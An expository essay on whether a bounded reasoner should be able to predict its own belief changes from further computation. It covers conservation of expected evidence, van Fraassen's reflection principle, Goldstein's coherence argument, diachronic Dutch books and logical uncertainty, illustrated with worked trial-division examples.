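# Whether a bounded reasoner should be able to predict its own belief changes from further computation

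## What conservation of expected evidence says, and why thinking is a harder case

Bayesian epistemology is the study of how strongly a reasoner should believe things, and how those strengths should change as evidence arrives. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow is 80% confident that it will rain. One of the field's elementary theorems is that a reasoner who follows the Bayesian rules cannot expect the next observation to raise or lower its credence on average.

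That theorem is about observations. But people often become more or less confident by working through an argument or finishing a sum, without observing anything new. An ideal Bayesian would never need to do this. Real reasoners do because they are bounded: they have limited time and memory, so they do not know all the consequences of what they believe. The theorem does not settle whether a bounded reasoner should be able to foresee, on average, how more thinking will change its mind.

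### The rule and its proof

The theorem needs two rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out. The first is that a reasoner's credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which holds, must be zero or more and sum to 1, and its credence in any claim must be the sum of its credences in the possibilities where the claim is true. The second rule, conditioning, applies when the reasoner learns a fact E. The reasoner sets its credence to zero in every possibility that E excludes, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Its new credence in a hypothesis H is then its old credence in H conditional on E, written P(H | E), which equals P(H and E) divided by P(E).

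Suppose someone picks a random whole number near one million and hides it from a reasoner, who must judge how likely it is to be prime. By the prime number theorem, as used in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), a random integer between 1 and N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same fraction is a good guide for integers close to N, so the reasoner's credence should be about 1/13.8, or 0.072. A friend then looks at the number and reports that it is odd. This rules out half the candidates and none of the primes, so conditioning on it doubles the credence to about 0.145.

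Go back to the moment before the friend speaks. Let H be "the number is prime" and E the report that it is odd.

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The first line follows from the additivity of probability, since H is true either with E or without it. The second line rewrites each term using the definition of conditional probability. The left side is the reasoner's present credence. The right side multiplies each credence the reasoner might end up with by the chance of ending up with it, then adds the results. This sum is the expected later credence of any reasoner who will update by conditioning. The same argument works for more than two outcomes.

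The rule takes its name from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Its example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches. In 1631 he described how their accusers treated both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt, on the grounds that witches take care to seem virtuous. No set of probabilities fits that pattern. If both findings raised the credence in guilt, the weighted average of the resulting credences would be higher than the starting credence, but the proof shows that the two must be equal.

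The proof has three conditions that are easy to overlook. The credences must obey the probability axioms, the reasoner must expect to condition on whatever it learns, and E and not-E must be the things it might actually learn. Abram Demski (2019) stresses the last condition in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The expected changes balance between making an observation and not making it, which may not be the same as hearing yes and hearing no. If the friend with the slip speaks up only on finding a factor, the friend can never report that the number is prime, so only the friend's silence can raise the reasoner's credence that it is.

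The weights P(E) and P(not-E) are the reasoner's own probabilities, so a badly misinformed reasoner who conditions on the evidence satisfies the equation as exactly as a well-informed one.

When reports come one after another, the rule applies afresh each time. Write P₀ for the starting credence, P₁ for the credence after one report, and so on. Given everything learned up to step t, the expected value of the next credence is the present one:

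E[Pₜ₊₁ | reports up to t] = Pₜ

Probability theorists call a sequence with this property a martingale. The standard example is the fortune of a gambler who plays only fair games. It goes up and down, but the expected gain from the next round is always zero, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Philosophers who defend the reflection principle hold that a person's present credence should match the credence they expect to have later, which is much the same equality treated as a norm in its own right.

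### Likely direction and average change

The friend then tests the number for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7, in that order. Finding a factor reduces the credence to zero, because a number near one million with such a small factor is composite. Ruling out a prime p as a factor multiplies the credence by p/(p − 1).

| Prime tested | Credence before | Chance that it divides the number | Credence if it does not | Expected credence after |
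|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.072 | 1/2 | 0.145 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.145 | 1/3 | 0.217 | 0.145 |
| 5 | 0.217 | 1/5 | 0.271 | 0.217 |
| 7 | 0.271 | 1/7 | 0.317 | 0.271 |

In the last row, the credence has a 6/7 chance of rising from 0.271 to 0.317 and a 1/7 chance of falling to 0. Its expected value is 6/7 × 0.317 + 1/7 × 0, which is 0.271 again, because the fall is six times as large as the rise but one-sixth as likely.

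So the reasoner can predict, with 86% confidence, which way its credence will move. People often think conservation of expected evidence forbids this. Demski's list of mistakes about the rule begins with the slogan "You can't predict that you'll update in a particular direction". He gives the example of a universal law that one already mostly believes. Each day without a counterexample raises the credence a little, while a counterexample would destroy it, so one can be as confident that the credence will rise as one is in the law itself. The slogan is exactly right only in symmetric cases, such as a credence of one half with evidence equally likely to point either way. The exception arises even for a fully classical Bayesian waiting for observations, so it doesn't depend on the special difficulties of mathematics.

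The likely direction of change can even depend on how far ahead one looks. When the credence is 0.271, the next test will probably raise it, but the whole remaining inquiry will probably lower it, because the number has a 0.729 chance of being composite and, if it is, enough tests will show this. Both forecasts are correct, and the average change is zero in both cases.

A forecaster whose credence has risen slightly ten times in a row may therefore have done nothing wrong. If foreseeable change is a fault at all, the fault would have to be predictable drift, meaning a change in credence whose average, counting both sign and size, can be foreseen to differ from zero. Counting rises and falls is not enough to detect such drift, because the count leaves out their sizes.

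### Why the proof does not reach thinking

Now suppose the reasoner opens the envelope, reads the slip and must do the divisions itself. The tests are the same and the same credences still look reasonable, but the proof no longer applies.

While the envelope was sealed, the reasoner did not know a fact about the world, the number on the slip. Now it knows the number and has only to work out what follows from it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the distinction with a computer running a known program. Someone may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss they did not see. The paper calls this empirical uncertainty, since no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin fell. They may also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and they have not had time to do the same. This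 is logical uncertainty, which they could resolve just by thinking.

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gives a version of this problem set on a street. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend who is bad at mental arithmetic offers ten-to-one odds against the number being prime. The number is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, so the reasoning in the table gives it about a 22% chance of being prime, and one takes the bet. The bet loses, because 7614829 is 271 × 28,099, but it was a good bet. Classical Bayesian theory does not allow a probability of 22% here. The numeral already contains all the information needed to determine whether the number is prime, so the probability can only be 0 or 1.

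The trouble comes from the axioms of probability. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, states three of the axioms: every logical truth has probability 1, no claim has a negative probability, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive claims holds is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that a claim cannot be more probable than anything it entails. If p entails q, then q holds either with p or without it, so P(q) equals P(p) plus P(q and not-p), and that last term cannot be negative.

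Apply this to a remote digit of pi, an example that the statistician Leonard Savage made standard in the 1960s. The longest computation that Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) records ran to 314 trillion digits, so the quadrillionth lies well beyond it. Asked whether that digit is a 7, a sensible person answers with a credence of about 0.1. But suppose that it is a 7. Then "the quadrillionth digit is a 7" is a theorem, and a theorem follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the result just derived, Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the denial and the credence must be 0. Either way, 0.1 breaks the rules. (Strictly, the digits of pi follow from the axioms of arithmetic and not from logic alone, but anyone certain of those axioms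 is in the same position.)

Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for this demand for certainty about every logical truth. Under it, conservation of expected evidence still holds for thinking, but only trivially. For a coherent reasoner looking at the slip, the credence that 7 divides the number is already 0 or 1, and so is the credence that the number is prime. The equation in the proof reduces to P(H) = P(H). Such a reasoner learns nothing from a computation, so it has no resulting belief change to predict. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, notes that coherent credences can still change when the reasoner accepts a new assumption that its axioms do not prove, such as the consistency of arithmetic. But they cannot represent a mathematician whose views change only because of having thought a bit longer.

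Dogramaci rejects the view, held by many Bayesians, that logical omniscience is an ideal that people only approximate. Dogramaci argues that nobody was irrational for being less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem before it was proved, and that unlimited speed and memory would make someone an ideal calculator, which is different from being ideally rational. Dogramaci seems right, but the dispute matters little here. Even if the ideal is sound, a logically omniscient reasoner's credences never change through thinking, so they can't show how a bounded reasoner's credences should change.

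A natural repair is to treat "this number is prime" as one more open possibility, true in some imagined worlds and false in others, and to condition on the result of a division as we would on a friend's report. Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) finds this kind of repair unhelpful. A chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate has all the relevant information but has failed to put it together, and it is hard to describe the impossible situation to which the player supposedly gave some credence. Schwarz thinks we need to model how agents store and retrieve information. If he is right, a finished calculation is less like a friend's report than it seems, and we can't assume that a theorem about reports also applies to calculations.

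The trial-division table doesn't establish that conservation of expected evidence carries over to thinking. The figures came out the same with the envelope open as with it shut because the reasoner took 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7, which are frequencies among all the numbers near one million, and used them as chances for the one number on the slip. This works well for small primes but less well if the reasoner keeps going. Proving a number prime by trial division requires testing only the primes up to its square root, a shortcut that *Arithmetic in Metamath, Case Study* (2015) describes as the method's biggest gain in efficiency. For a number just under one million, those are the 168 primes below 1,000. Multiplying 0.072 by p/(p − 1) for every one of them gives about 0.89, even though a number that has survived all 168 tests is certainly prime.

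The missing 0.11 comes from treating each test as independent of the others. If the tests were independent, about 8.1% of numbers near one million would survive all of them, but only the primes do, and they make up about 7.2%. A reasoner who follows the multiplication rule throughout expects no drift at any single test, by its own figures, yet can foresee a jump of 0.11 once the tests run out. Christiano, Neyman and Xu give a starker example of the problem with assuming independence. The kind of estimate that implies there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart also implies there are infinitely many pairs one apart. A moment's thought shows that the second conclusion is false, since one number in each such pair is even and 2 is the only even prime.

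### Who does the predicting

A sequence of credences is a martingale only relative to some set of probabilities and some body of information. Changing either may make a drift appear or vanish. Part of the dispute over foreseeable change depends on whose probabilities and information a writer has in mind, and there are at least three candidates.

One possible predictor is the reasoner itself, using its current credences and the computing it has done so far. With 2, 3 and 5 ruled out and 7 still to try, it gives a 1/7 chance that 7 is a factor and expects its credence not to change on average.

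An observer with more computing power can also predict the reasoner's belief changes. Suppose the number on the slip is 1,000,001, which is 101 × 9,901. An observer who has factored it knows that the reasoner's credence that it is prime will rise with each of the 25 primes below 100, including by 0.045 at the test for 7, reach about 0.60, and then collapse at 101. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the same observation about betting. A bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the reasoner does not can arrange a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that the reasoner finds acceptable when each is offered but that together guarantee it a loss. An observer who knows all the answers can predict which way any credence strictly between 0 and 1 in a mathematical claim will move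 when the reasoner works out the truth.

The remaining candidate is a statistician who averages over many questions and need not know the answer to any of them in advance. Give the statistician 700 random slips on which the reasoner has already ruled out 2, 3 and 5. The reasoner's credences that the numbers are prime add up to 190. The test for 7 will strike out about 100 of the slips and raise the other 600 to 0.317 each, which adds up to 190 again, and about 190 of the numbers are in fact prime. Kosoy takes this approach, scoring a method of estimation by its average squared error over a whole distribution of problems and counting a fast method as optimal if no other fast method does appreciably better. Under some further assumptions, such methods are calibrated, so the answer is yes for about 30% of the problems to which they give about 30%. Someone has to choose the distribution, however.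 For slips near one million the choice is obvious. For a single claim about all numbers, such as that no odd number is perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors), it is much less clear which other questions belong in the average.

The statistician and the reasoner can disagree even when the reasoner is consistent by its own standards. Suppose the reasoner knows nothing about how common primes are and initially gives every number a probability of 0.5 of being prime, because each number is either prime or not. It may expect its probabilities to average 0.5 after it finishes calculating. The statistician, who has seen a few hundred of these numbers factored, expects the final average to be 0.072.

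## The case that foreseeable change is a fault: reflection and betting losses

Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.40 in some claim today and expects, on average, to have a credence of 0.60 in it tomorrow. The reasoner can see this drift using only its own probabilities, so it seems odd for it to stay at 0.40 instead of raising its credence now.

In the early 1980s the philosopher Bas van Fraassen and the statistician Michael Goldstein each argued that something has gone wrong when a reasoner can predict how its own beliefs will change. Neither argument depends on what causes the change, so both seem to apply to further thinking as much as to gathering evidence.

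### The reflection principle

Van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle in "Belief and the Will" (1984). Write P₀ for the reasoner's credences today and P₁ for its credences at some later time. The principle, as Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, sets it out, is:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

In words, if the reasoner supposes that its later credence in A will be r, its credence in A on that supposition is r. It treats its later self as an expert. The principle applies only to values of r that the reasoner thinks it might reach.

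Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, separates this strong form from two weaker ones. The expectation form equates today's credence with the average of the credences the reasoner thinks it may have later, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is:

P₀(A) = E₀[P₁(A)]

The weakest form demands only that today's credence lie somewhere in the range of those possible later credences.

The strong form implies the expectation form. Today's credence in A is the sum, over every possible r, of P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) times the probability that the later credence will be r. Under the strong form, each conditional credence equals r, so the sum is the expected later credence.

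Briggs reports an example of Patrick Maher's in which you violate reflection even though you expect no change in your credence on average. Your friend Persi, a magician, is going to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and you are sure that he will convince you completely of whatever he says. You are equally likely to end up certain of heads or certain of tails, so your expected later credence in heads is 0.5, the same as your present one. But you expect to become overconfident, because if he convinces you of heads, the chance of heads will be only 0.95, since there is a 10% chance that he was guessing and half of all guesses are wrong.

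Forbidding predictable drift in belief is the expectation form of reflection, which requires a reasoner's current credence to equal its expected future credence. A reasoner can meet this requirement and still expect to overreact to everything it hears, as long as the upward and downward overreactions cancel on average.

### Two days of betting

A reasoner with a credence of 0.40 in a claim H regards 40 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if H is true, and will buy or sell at that price. A bookie buys one of these tickets from the reasoner today for 40 cents.

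Suppose first that the reasoner is certain its credence will be 0.60 tomorrow. The bookie waits a day and sells the ticket back to the reasoner for 60 cents. Neither now owes the other anything on H, and the reasoner has fallen to a Dutch book, losing 20 cents whether H is true or false.

More often, a reasoner will not know exactly what its credence will become. Suppose it thinks 0.30 and 0.90 are equally likely, which again gives an expected value of 0.60. If its credence falls to 0.30, it buys the ticket back for 30 cents and gains 10 cents. If its credence rises to 0.90, it buys the ticket back for 90 cents and loses 50. Its average loss is still 20 cents, but it makes money half the time, so the bookie is not guaranteed a profit.

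The bookie can guarantee a profit by adding a bet on the reasoner's future credence. Along with buying the ticket, the bookie sells the reasoner a certificate that will pay, in dollars, the reasoner's credence in H tomorrow. The reasoner expects this to pay 60 cents, so it will buy the certificate for 60 cents.

| The reasoner's trades, in cents | If tomorrow's credence is 0.30 | If tomorrow's credence is 0.90 |
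|---|---|---|
| Sells the ticket today | +40 | +40 |
| Buys the certificate today | −60 | −60 |
| Collects on the certificate tomorrow | +30 | +90 |
| Buys the ticket back tomorrow | −30 | −90 |
| Total | −20 | −20 |

The reasoner pays the same amount for the ticket as it receives from the certificate, so these two payments cancel. The bookie's profit is the gap between the reasoner's credence today and the credence it expects to have tomorrow. If the reasoner expects its credence to fall, the bookie reverses every trade. The profit is zero only when the two credences are equal, which is the expectation form of reflection.

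Van Fraassen's own betting argument was for the strong form, and it shows that even people who expect no drift can face a sure loss. If you are the listener in Maher's example, a bookie can pay you 95 cents for a dollar ticket on heads, with the sale cancelled unless Persi convinces you of heads. If he does, you will be willing to pay a dollar to get the ticket back, and the bookie gains 5 cents. The bookie also bets you 2.5 cents at even odds that Persi will not convince you of heads. Either way, the bookie ends up with 2.5 cents.

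Briggs notes that Isaac Levi and Maher both objected to betting arguments that run over several days, because a reasoner who foresees the whole sequence of trades will refuse the first one. But refusing to trade does not change the reasoner's prices. It still values the ticket at 40 cents and expects to value it at 60 cents tomorrow, and the bets only express that disagreement in money.

It is harder to say whether this disagreement is the kind that matters, and David Christensen argued in 1991 that it is not. If one person values the ticket at 40 cents and another values it at 60, a bookie can make money from the two of them together, yet neither is irrational. Christensen saw no reason to judge one person on two different days differently. Briggs answers that people reason and make plans over time, and could do neither if their earlier and later selves had no more need to agree than two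 strangers. That seems right, but it shows only that some agreement over time is necessary, and reflection demands a great deal.

### Goldstein's version

Goldstein's 1983 paper was "The Prevision of a Prevision". "Prevision" is the probabilist Bruno de Finetti's word for an expectation. Huttegger describes the paper's coherence argument as more general than van Fraassen's, because it covers estimates of any quantity as well as credences. Goldstein later restated the argument in *Temporal coherence*.

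Suppose you must name a number z as your estimate of an unknown quantity Z, and will pay a penalty proportional to (Z − z)². The number you would choose is your expectation of Z. Goldstein sets the penalties in tickets for a single-prize lottery, so that how much people value an extra dollar makes no difference. He then adds the principle that if you know now, as a matter of logic, that tomorrow you will not strictly prefer penalty B to penalty A, you should not strictly prefer B to A today.

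Tomorrow you will have some expectation of Z, written E₁(Z), and you will prefer it to every other number you could name. So today you must expect it to do at least as well as any other rule for choosing a number tomorrow. One such rule is to take tomorrow's expectation and add a constant c. For every c, then:

E₀[(Z − E₁(Z))²] ≤ E₀[(Z − E₁(Z) − c)²]

Multiplying out the right-hand side and cancelling leaves:

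0 ≤ c² − 2c × E₀[Z − E₁(Z)]

If the last expectation were nonzero, a small c with the same sign would break the inequality. It must therefore be zero, so E₀(Z) = E₀[E₁(Z)]. When Z is defined as 1 if H is true and 0 if not, this is again the expectation form of reflection.

The reasoner who assigns 0.40 today and expects to assign 0.60 tomorrow fails this test. Given its current beliefs, it expects that subtracting 0.20 from whatever it believes tomorrow would cut its squared error by 0.04 on average. It also knows that tomorrow it will see no reason to make the correction.

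This argument involves no bookie, so there is less reason to suspect that it is about money rather than belief. Huttegger extends the idea by deriving reflection principles from the aim of minimising expected inaccuracy, for a class of inaccuracy measures.

Goldstein also gets a result about conditioning that bears directly on thinking. Suppose that by tomorrow you will have learned which one of several possibilities D₁, D₂ and so on is true. Your actual credence in B tomorrow will be:

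P₁(B) = P₀(B | D) + R

Here D is whichever possibility turns out to be true, and R is a remainder that can be large but whose expected value today is zero, whichever possibility that is. So the conditional credence is today's forecast of tomorrow's opinion, and the two may differ. Goldstein allows for a difference because people may have unanticipated insights in the meantime.

Goldstein calls his principle about time a weak, testable condition that will often seem reasonable, "not a rationality requirement" that everyone must accept. His exception is Doctor Jekyll, who knows he will be Mister Hyde tomorrow and thinks Hyde's judgement inferior, so he has no reason to bring his preferences into line with Hyde's. Goldstein (1997), in *Prior inferences for posterior judgements*, describes the project as a search for the minimal assumptions that let people say anything useful today about their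 later judgements. A principle with exceptions is good enough for that purpose.

### When reflection gives bad advice

The philosophical literature contains other cases like Jekyll's. Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain you are about to take it, reflection requires you to be 99% confident of this now. William Talbott imagined someone eating spaghetti who knows that they will later forget this dinner and remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection requires them to have a credence of 0.10 that they are eating spaghetti, even though the plate is in front of them. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, reports that most philosophers find the principle implausible because of cases like these.

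In both cases the foreseen drift is enormous and the sensible response is to ignore it. Yet the betting argument still works. A bookie sells the diner a spaghetti ticket for nearly a dollar, buys it back for 10 cents after the diner has forgotten the dinner, and makes almost 90 cents. The diner loses the money, but no one would say that the diner's beliefs at the table were unreasonable. The argument therefore proves too much, because it implies that people are irrational if they expect to forget things.

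Van Fraassen (1995) returned to the principle to answer critics, whose examples mostly resembled the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his reason when he heard the sirens. He generalised it and stopped relying on Dutch books. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reads even the original version as about learning, or about favourable changes in belief generally. On that reading, the drug and forgetting cases were never counterexamples, because nobody regards either as a way of learning.

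Briggs states the restriction exactly. Reflection holds if the reasoner is certain that it will reach its later credence by conditioning on what it learns, and that what it learns will be true. This is because if a piece of evidence would move the reasoner's credence to r, its current credence conditional on that evidence is already r. Its credence conditional on getting some such evidence, whichever it is, must then also be r. LSQ breaks the first condition if it distorts how people respond to their evidence, and the second if it plants false evidence in their minds. Forgetting also breaks the first. The proof also assumes that reasoners know their own credences and can be sure that conditioning is the right response to evidence. Some philosophers argue that reflection can fail for a rational person whose evidence is ambiguous.

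Few people are certain that they will always reason perfectly. For everyone else, Briggs offers a corrected equation:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which the reasoner expects a later credence of r to exceed what conditioning on true evidence would support. D is 0.05 for the listener convinced by Persi. Someone about to take LSQ learns nothing about flight from becoming confident that they can fly, so D is 0.99 minus their present credence, which leaves that credence unchanged.

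As Briggs acknowledges, this equation follows from the probability calculus alone, so it can't be used to decide which future opinions to trust. The average of D over all possible later credences, weighted by the chance of each, equals the expected later credence minus the present one. A reasoner that expects its credence to rise by 0.20 must therefore think that its later credence will be, on average, 0.20 too high.

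This doesn't mean that the reasoner must regard its later self as worse informed. Suppose it has a credence of 0.40 in a mathematical claim and plans to spend an evening working on it. It believes it will finish at 0.95 if the claim is true and at 0.20 if it is false. Its expected later credence is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.50, so it foresees a rise of 0.10. The evening is still worth spending, because it cuts the expected squared error from 0.24 to 0.025. The reasoner should stay at 0.40 rather than move to 0.50 now, do the work, and remember afterwards that a final credence of 0.20 means the claim is false. When a reasoner foresees drift, the fault may lie in the later credence rather than the present one, and the betting argument can't be used to determine which is at fault.

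In *Distorted Reflection* (2009), the published version of this work, Briggs concludes that the Dutch book against people who violate reflection exposes self-doubt rather than incoherence. Believing both a claim and its denial is incoherent, because the two cannot both be true, but someone who suspects that they hold two such beliefs may well be right. Briggs distinguishes the two faults by asking whether the bets would lose in every possible world, including worlds where the bettor's credences are different. The bets against a person who plans to break the rule of conditioning would, provided that the person does not mistake the evidence. The bets against a person who violates reflection lose only given what that person actually believes. The diner and the drug-taker doubt their later selves with good reason.

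### Does thinking count as learning?

Briggs's exact conditions do not fit a calculation. They require a list of things the reasoner might learn and a credence conditional on each, but a coherent reasoner already gives each possible result of a calculation a probability of 0 or 1, as the previous section explained.

Huttegger's framework is more accommodating. It covers what the philosopher Brian Skyrms called black-box learning, in which a person expects to change their mind but cannot describe beforehand what will change it. Huttegger's examples include someone who is "just going to think about some topic". The framework treats the person's later credence as an unknown quantity instead of listing possible evidence. The person must already understand claims such as "my credence in A will be 0.6" and have probabilities for them, but doesn't need to know how the change will come about. In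 this setting the strong form of reflection is the martingale property. Huttegger notes that this property does not follow from the earlier results about conditional probability and requires a further argument, from betting or from accuracy. It applies to people who consider themselves to update rationally.

Whether a foreseeable change is a fault therefore depends on what the reasoner thinks of its own reasoning. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock described a character called Rational Joe, who sometimes gives his evidence too much or too little weight, corrects any error he notices, and expects the errors in the two directions to balance. Briggs says Joe obeys reflection, but strictly the balance guarantees only the expectation form, because Joe might still expect to be overconfident in both directions. He is a fair model of a person doing long division by hand, who may well make mistakes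 but has no reason to expect them to favour one answer.

Someone lying awake over a list of symptoms may know from experience that by three in the morning they will be surer of being ill than the symptoms warrant. This change comes from further thinking, with no drug and no forgetting, but it is more like the effect of the drug LSQ than like long division. Reflection does not require this person to adopt that later confidence at bedtime. It applies only to thinking whose result the reasoner would accept without correction. Much calculation and careful argument meets that condition.

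### Radical probabilism

If thinking can be a legitimate way to change one's mind, we need a theory that does not reduce every change of belief to conditioning on an observation. Richard Jeffrey had been developing such a theory, which he called radical probabilism, for reasons unrelated to mathematics or limited computing power. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* (Bradley, 2005), the theory holds that learning has no ideal, unbiased starting point and that a change of belief can be justified without learning anything for certain.

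Jeffrey's best-known rule deals with uncertain evidence. Suppose the friend with the hidden number near one million mumbles, and the listener becomes 90% sure that he said it was odd. The listener's credence that the number is prime should be 0.145 if it is odd and 0 if it is even. The new credence is a weighted average of the two, 0.9 × 0.145 + 0.1 × 0, or about 0.13. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which the listener hears clearly.

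This rule still keeps conditional credences fixed, a condition known as rigidity. The listener changes its mind about whether the number is odd but not about how likely an odd number is to be prime. Radical probabilism allows those conditional credences to change as well. Bradley argues that such a change can be basic, meaning that it cannot be analysed as conditioning on some fact. Thinking often changes conditional credences. For example, someone who works out that an argument is weaker than it looked has changed their view of how strongly its premises support its conclusion.

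David Lewis devised a famous betting argument that seems to rule out foreseeable changes in belief. It supports conditioning as the only acceptable way to respond to evidence. Suppose a reasoner gives E a probability of 0.4 and has a credence of 0.5 in H conditional on E, but plans to raise its credence in H to 0.7 if it learns E. A bookie pays it 50 cents for a dollar ticket on H, with the sale cancelled if E is false. If E is true, the reasoner will buy the ticket back for 70 cents, which gives the bookie 20 cents. The bookie also offers a side bet that the reasoner regards as fair, in which the bookie loses 12 cents if E is true and wins 8 cents if it is false. The bookie then gains 8 cents in either case.

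Every step depends on the figure 0.7. The bookie buys the ticket rather than selling it because the reasoner plans to raise its price. If the reasoner has no plan and, after learning E, is as likely to go to 0.3 as to 0.7, the bookie is as likely to lose 20 cents on the same purchase as to gain 20 cents. Lewis's argument therefore shows only that a reasoner who knows how it will respond to some piece of evidence should plan to condition on it. The argument does not apply to a reasoner who would still have to work out its response after learning the evidence.

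Any single change of mind may be acceptable, apart from raising a credence that was zero, and it need not follow Bayes' rule, but the expected net change must still be zero. This constraint is another form of Goldstein's zero-average remainder. If the reasoner's possible credences after learning E averaged 0.6 by its own estimate, instead of 0.5, the bookie could again make a sure profit by selling it a certificate on its later credence, cancelled if E is false. Conservation of expected evidence, which a classical Bayesian gets as a by-product of conditioning, is one of the few rules that still constrain a radical probabilist.

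By a standard theorem, a martingale confined between 0 and 1 converges to a limit with probability 1. Skyrms and the statistician Sandy Zabell used results of this kind to argue that a radical probabilist must expect its opinions to converge eventually, even if it changes its mind many times along the way.

Jeffrey's theory suits a bounded reasoner better than it suits the people he had in mind. A bounded reasoner may follow a fixed rule, and know the rule, but still be unable to say where it will lead without doing the computation, whereas it can be puzzling how an ideal agent could fail to know its own method of updating.

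### What the proof needs

The two-day argument requires only a claim, the reasoner's price for it on each day, and the reasoner's expectation of the second price. It doesn't assume that the reasoner is certain of all logical truths, so unlike the classical proof, it applies to belief changes that come from thinking. No one has to find out whether H is true, because the reasoner always ends up with its ticket back, so the argument also works for a claim that no one may ever settle, such as that there are no odd perfect numbers.

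But the argument does need bets on the reasoner's own future beliefs, and critics have reasonably asked whether a bounded reasoner must have opinions about those. A program that runs trial divisions and outputs a probability doesn't forecast its next output, so it can't be cheated over a certificate it has no way of pricing. This limits the argument without refuting it, because the argument only concerns drift that the reasoner foresees, and a reasoner that doesn't forecast its own credences foresees none. Someone else, such as a statistician, would have to find any pattern in the program's errors.

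The terms of the certificate raise a more serious problem. The payments cancel only if the certificate pays out on the credence at which the reasoner will trade tomorrow. But then the sure loss arises whether that credence comes from careful thought or from a drug, so the argument is open to every counterexample above. If the certificate instead pays out on the credence the reasoner would reach by thinking properly, the counterexamples no longer apply, but the loss is no longer guaranteed. A drugged reasoner might trade the ticket at 99 cents while its certificate paid 2 cents. The loss is sure only if the reasoner is certain today that tomorrow's credence will come from proper thinking. This version also needs an account of what counts as proper thinking, which the betting argument does not provide.

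A smaller worry is that someone holding a certificate that pays more the more confident they become has a reason to become confident. The scheme takes the money back through the price of the ticket, so the incentive is weak, but the bookie must still assume that making the bets does not change how the reasoner thinks.

### The bookie who can calculate

Even if these points are granted, betting arguments face a difficulty that is special to computation. In the example of the slip bearing 1,000,001, the reasoner's credence that the number is prime is at one point 0.271. A bookie who has factored the number can then charge the reasoner 27 cents for a worthless ticket that pays $1 if the number is prime. Or the bookie can buy such a ticket from the reasoner for 27 cents and sell it back for about 60 cents just before the reasoner tests whether 101 divides the number, although the reasoner foresees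 no drift in its credence at any step.

Nobody would call the reasoner irrational for losing these bets, since the bookie won by having done more arithmetic. If a reasoner were at fault whenever some possible bookie could beat it, then every reasoner that had not finished all of mathematics would be at fault, and the betting argument would not count against drift in particular.

The traditional way to keep such contests fair is to let the bookie know the reasoner's credences but no facts that the reasoner lacks. This works for bets on coins and weather. It fails for bets on calculations, because both can read the number on the slip and the bookie can gain an advantage just by computing more. If the reasoner is a program, a bookie with a copy and a faster computer can also run it ahead to learn tomorrow's credence. The uncertainty that saved the radical probabilist from Lewis's argument was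 only about the result of a computation, which this bookie has already done.

So the argument must limit how much the bookie may calculate as well as what the bookie may know. A bookie allowed to do no more thinking than the reasoner has already done can exploit only drift that the reasoner itself foresees. That standard is too lenient, because it finds no fault with a reasoner who starts every number near one million at a 0.5 probability of being prime and expects the average to stay there. A bookie who had kept a tally of a few hundred answers could keep selling this reasoner tickets at 50 cents, pay out on about 7% of them, and make an average of 43 cents on each. If the bookie may calculate without limit, on the other hand, every bounded reasoner counts as at fault.

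A reasoner could have noticed from a tally that primes are rare with very little work, whereas factoring a number hundreds of digits long may take more computation than it could ever do. It is therefore natural to count only losses to strategies that take little computation, as Garrabrant and colleagues do for their logical inductors. The definition of a loss has to change too. The bookie with the tally risks losing 50 cents on any one ticket and can count on a profit only over many, so the reasoner would not be at fault under a standard that counts only guaranteed losses.

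## Treating a computation as an experiment and conditioning on its result

Someone about to read a thermometer has a probability for each possible reading and will condition on the one that appears. A reasoner about to run a calculation could likewise give each possible output a probability, run the calculation and condition on the result. Every step of the proof for observations then applies to the calculation too, so the expected change in the reasoner's credence is zero. This rules out predictable drift without a betting argument.

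The output is whatever the computation has produced when it stops, which need not be the answer to the question. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 that no odd number is perfect, and runs a program that searches for an odd perfect number for an hour. They think the program has a 1% chance of finding one in that time if one exists. The probability that it finds one is therefore 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, and finding one would lower their credence to 0. Finding none would raise it to 0.9/0.999, or about 0.9009. The average of these two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.9, the credence they started with.

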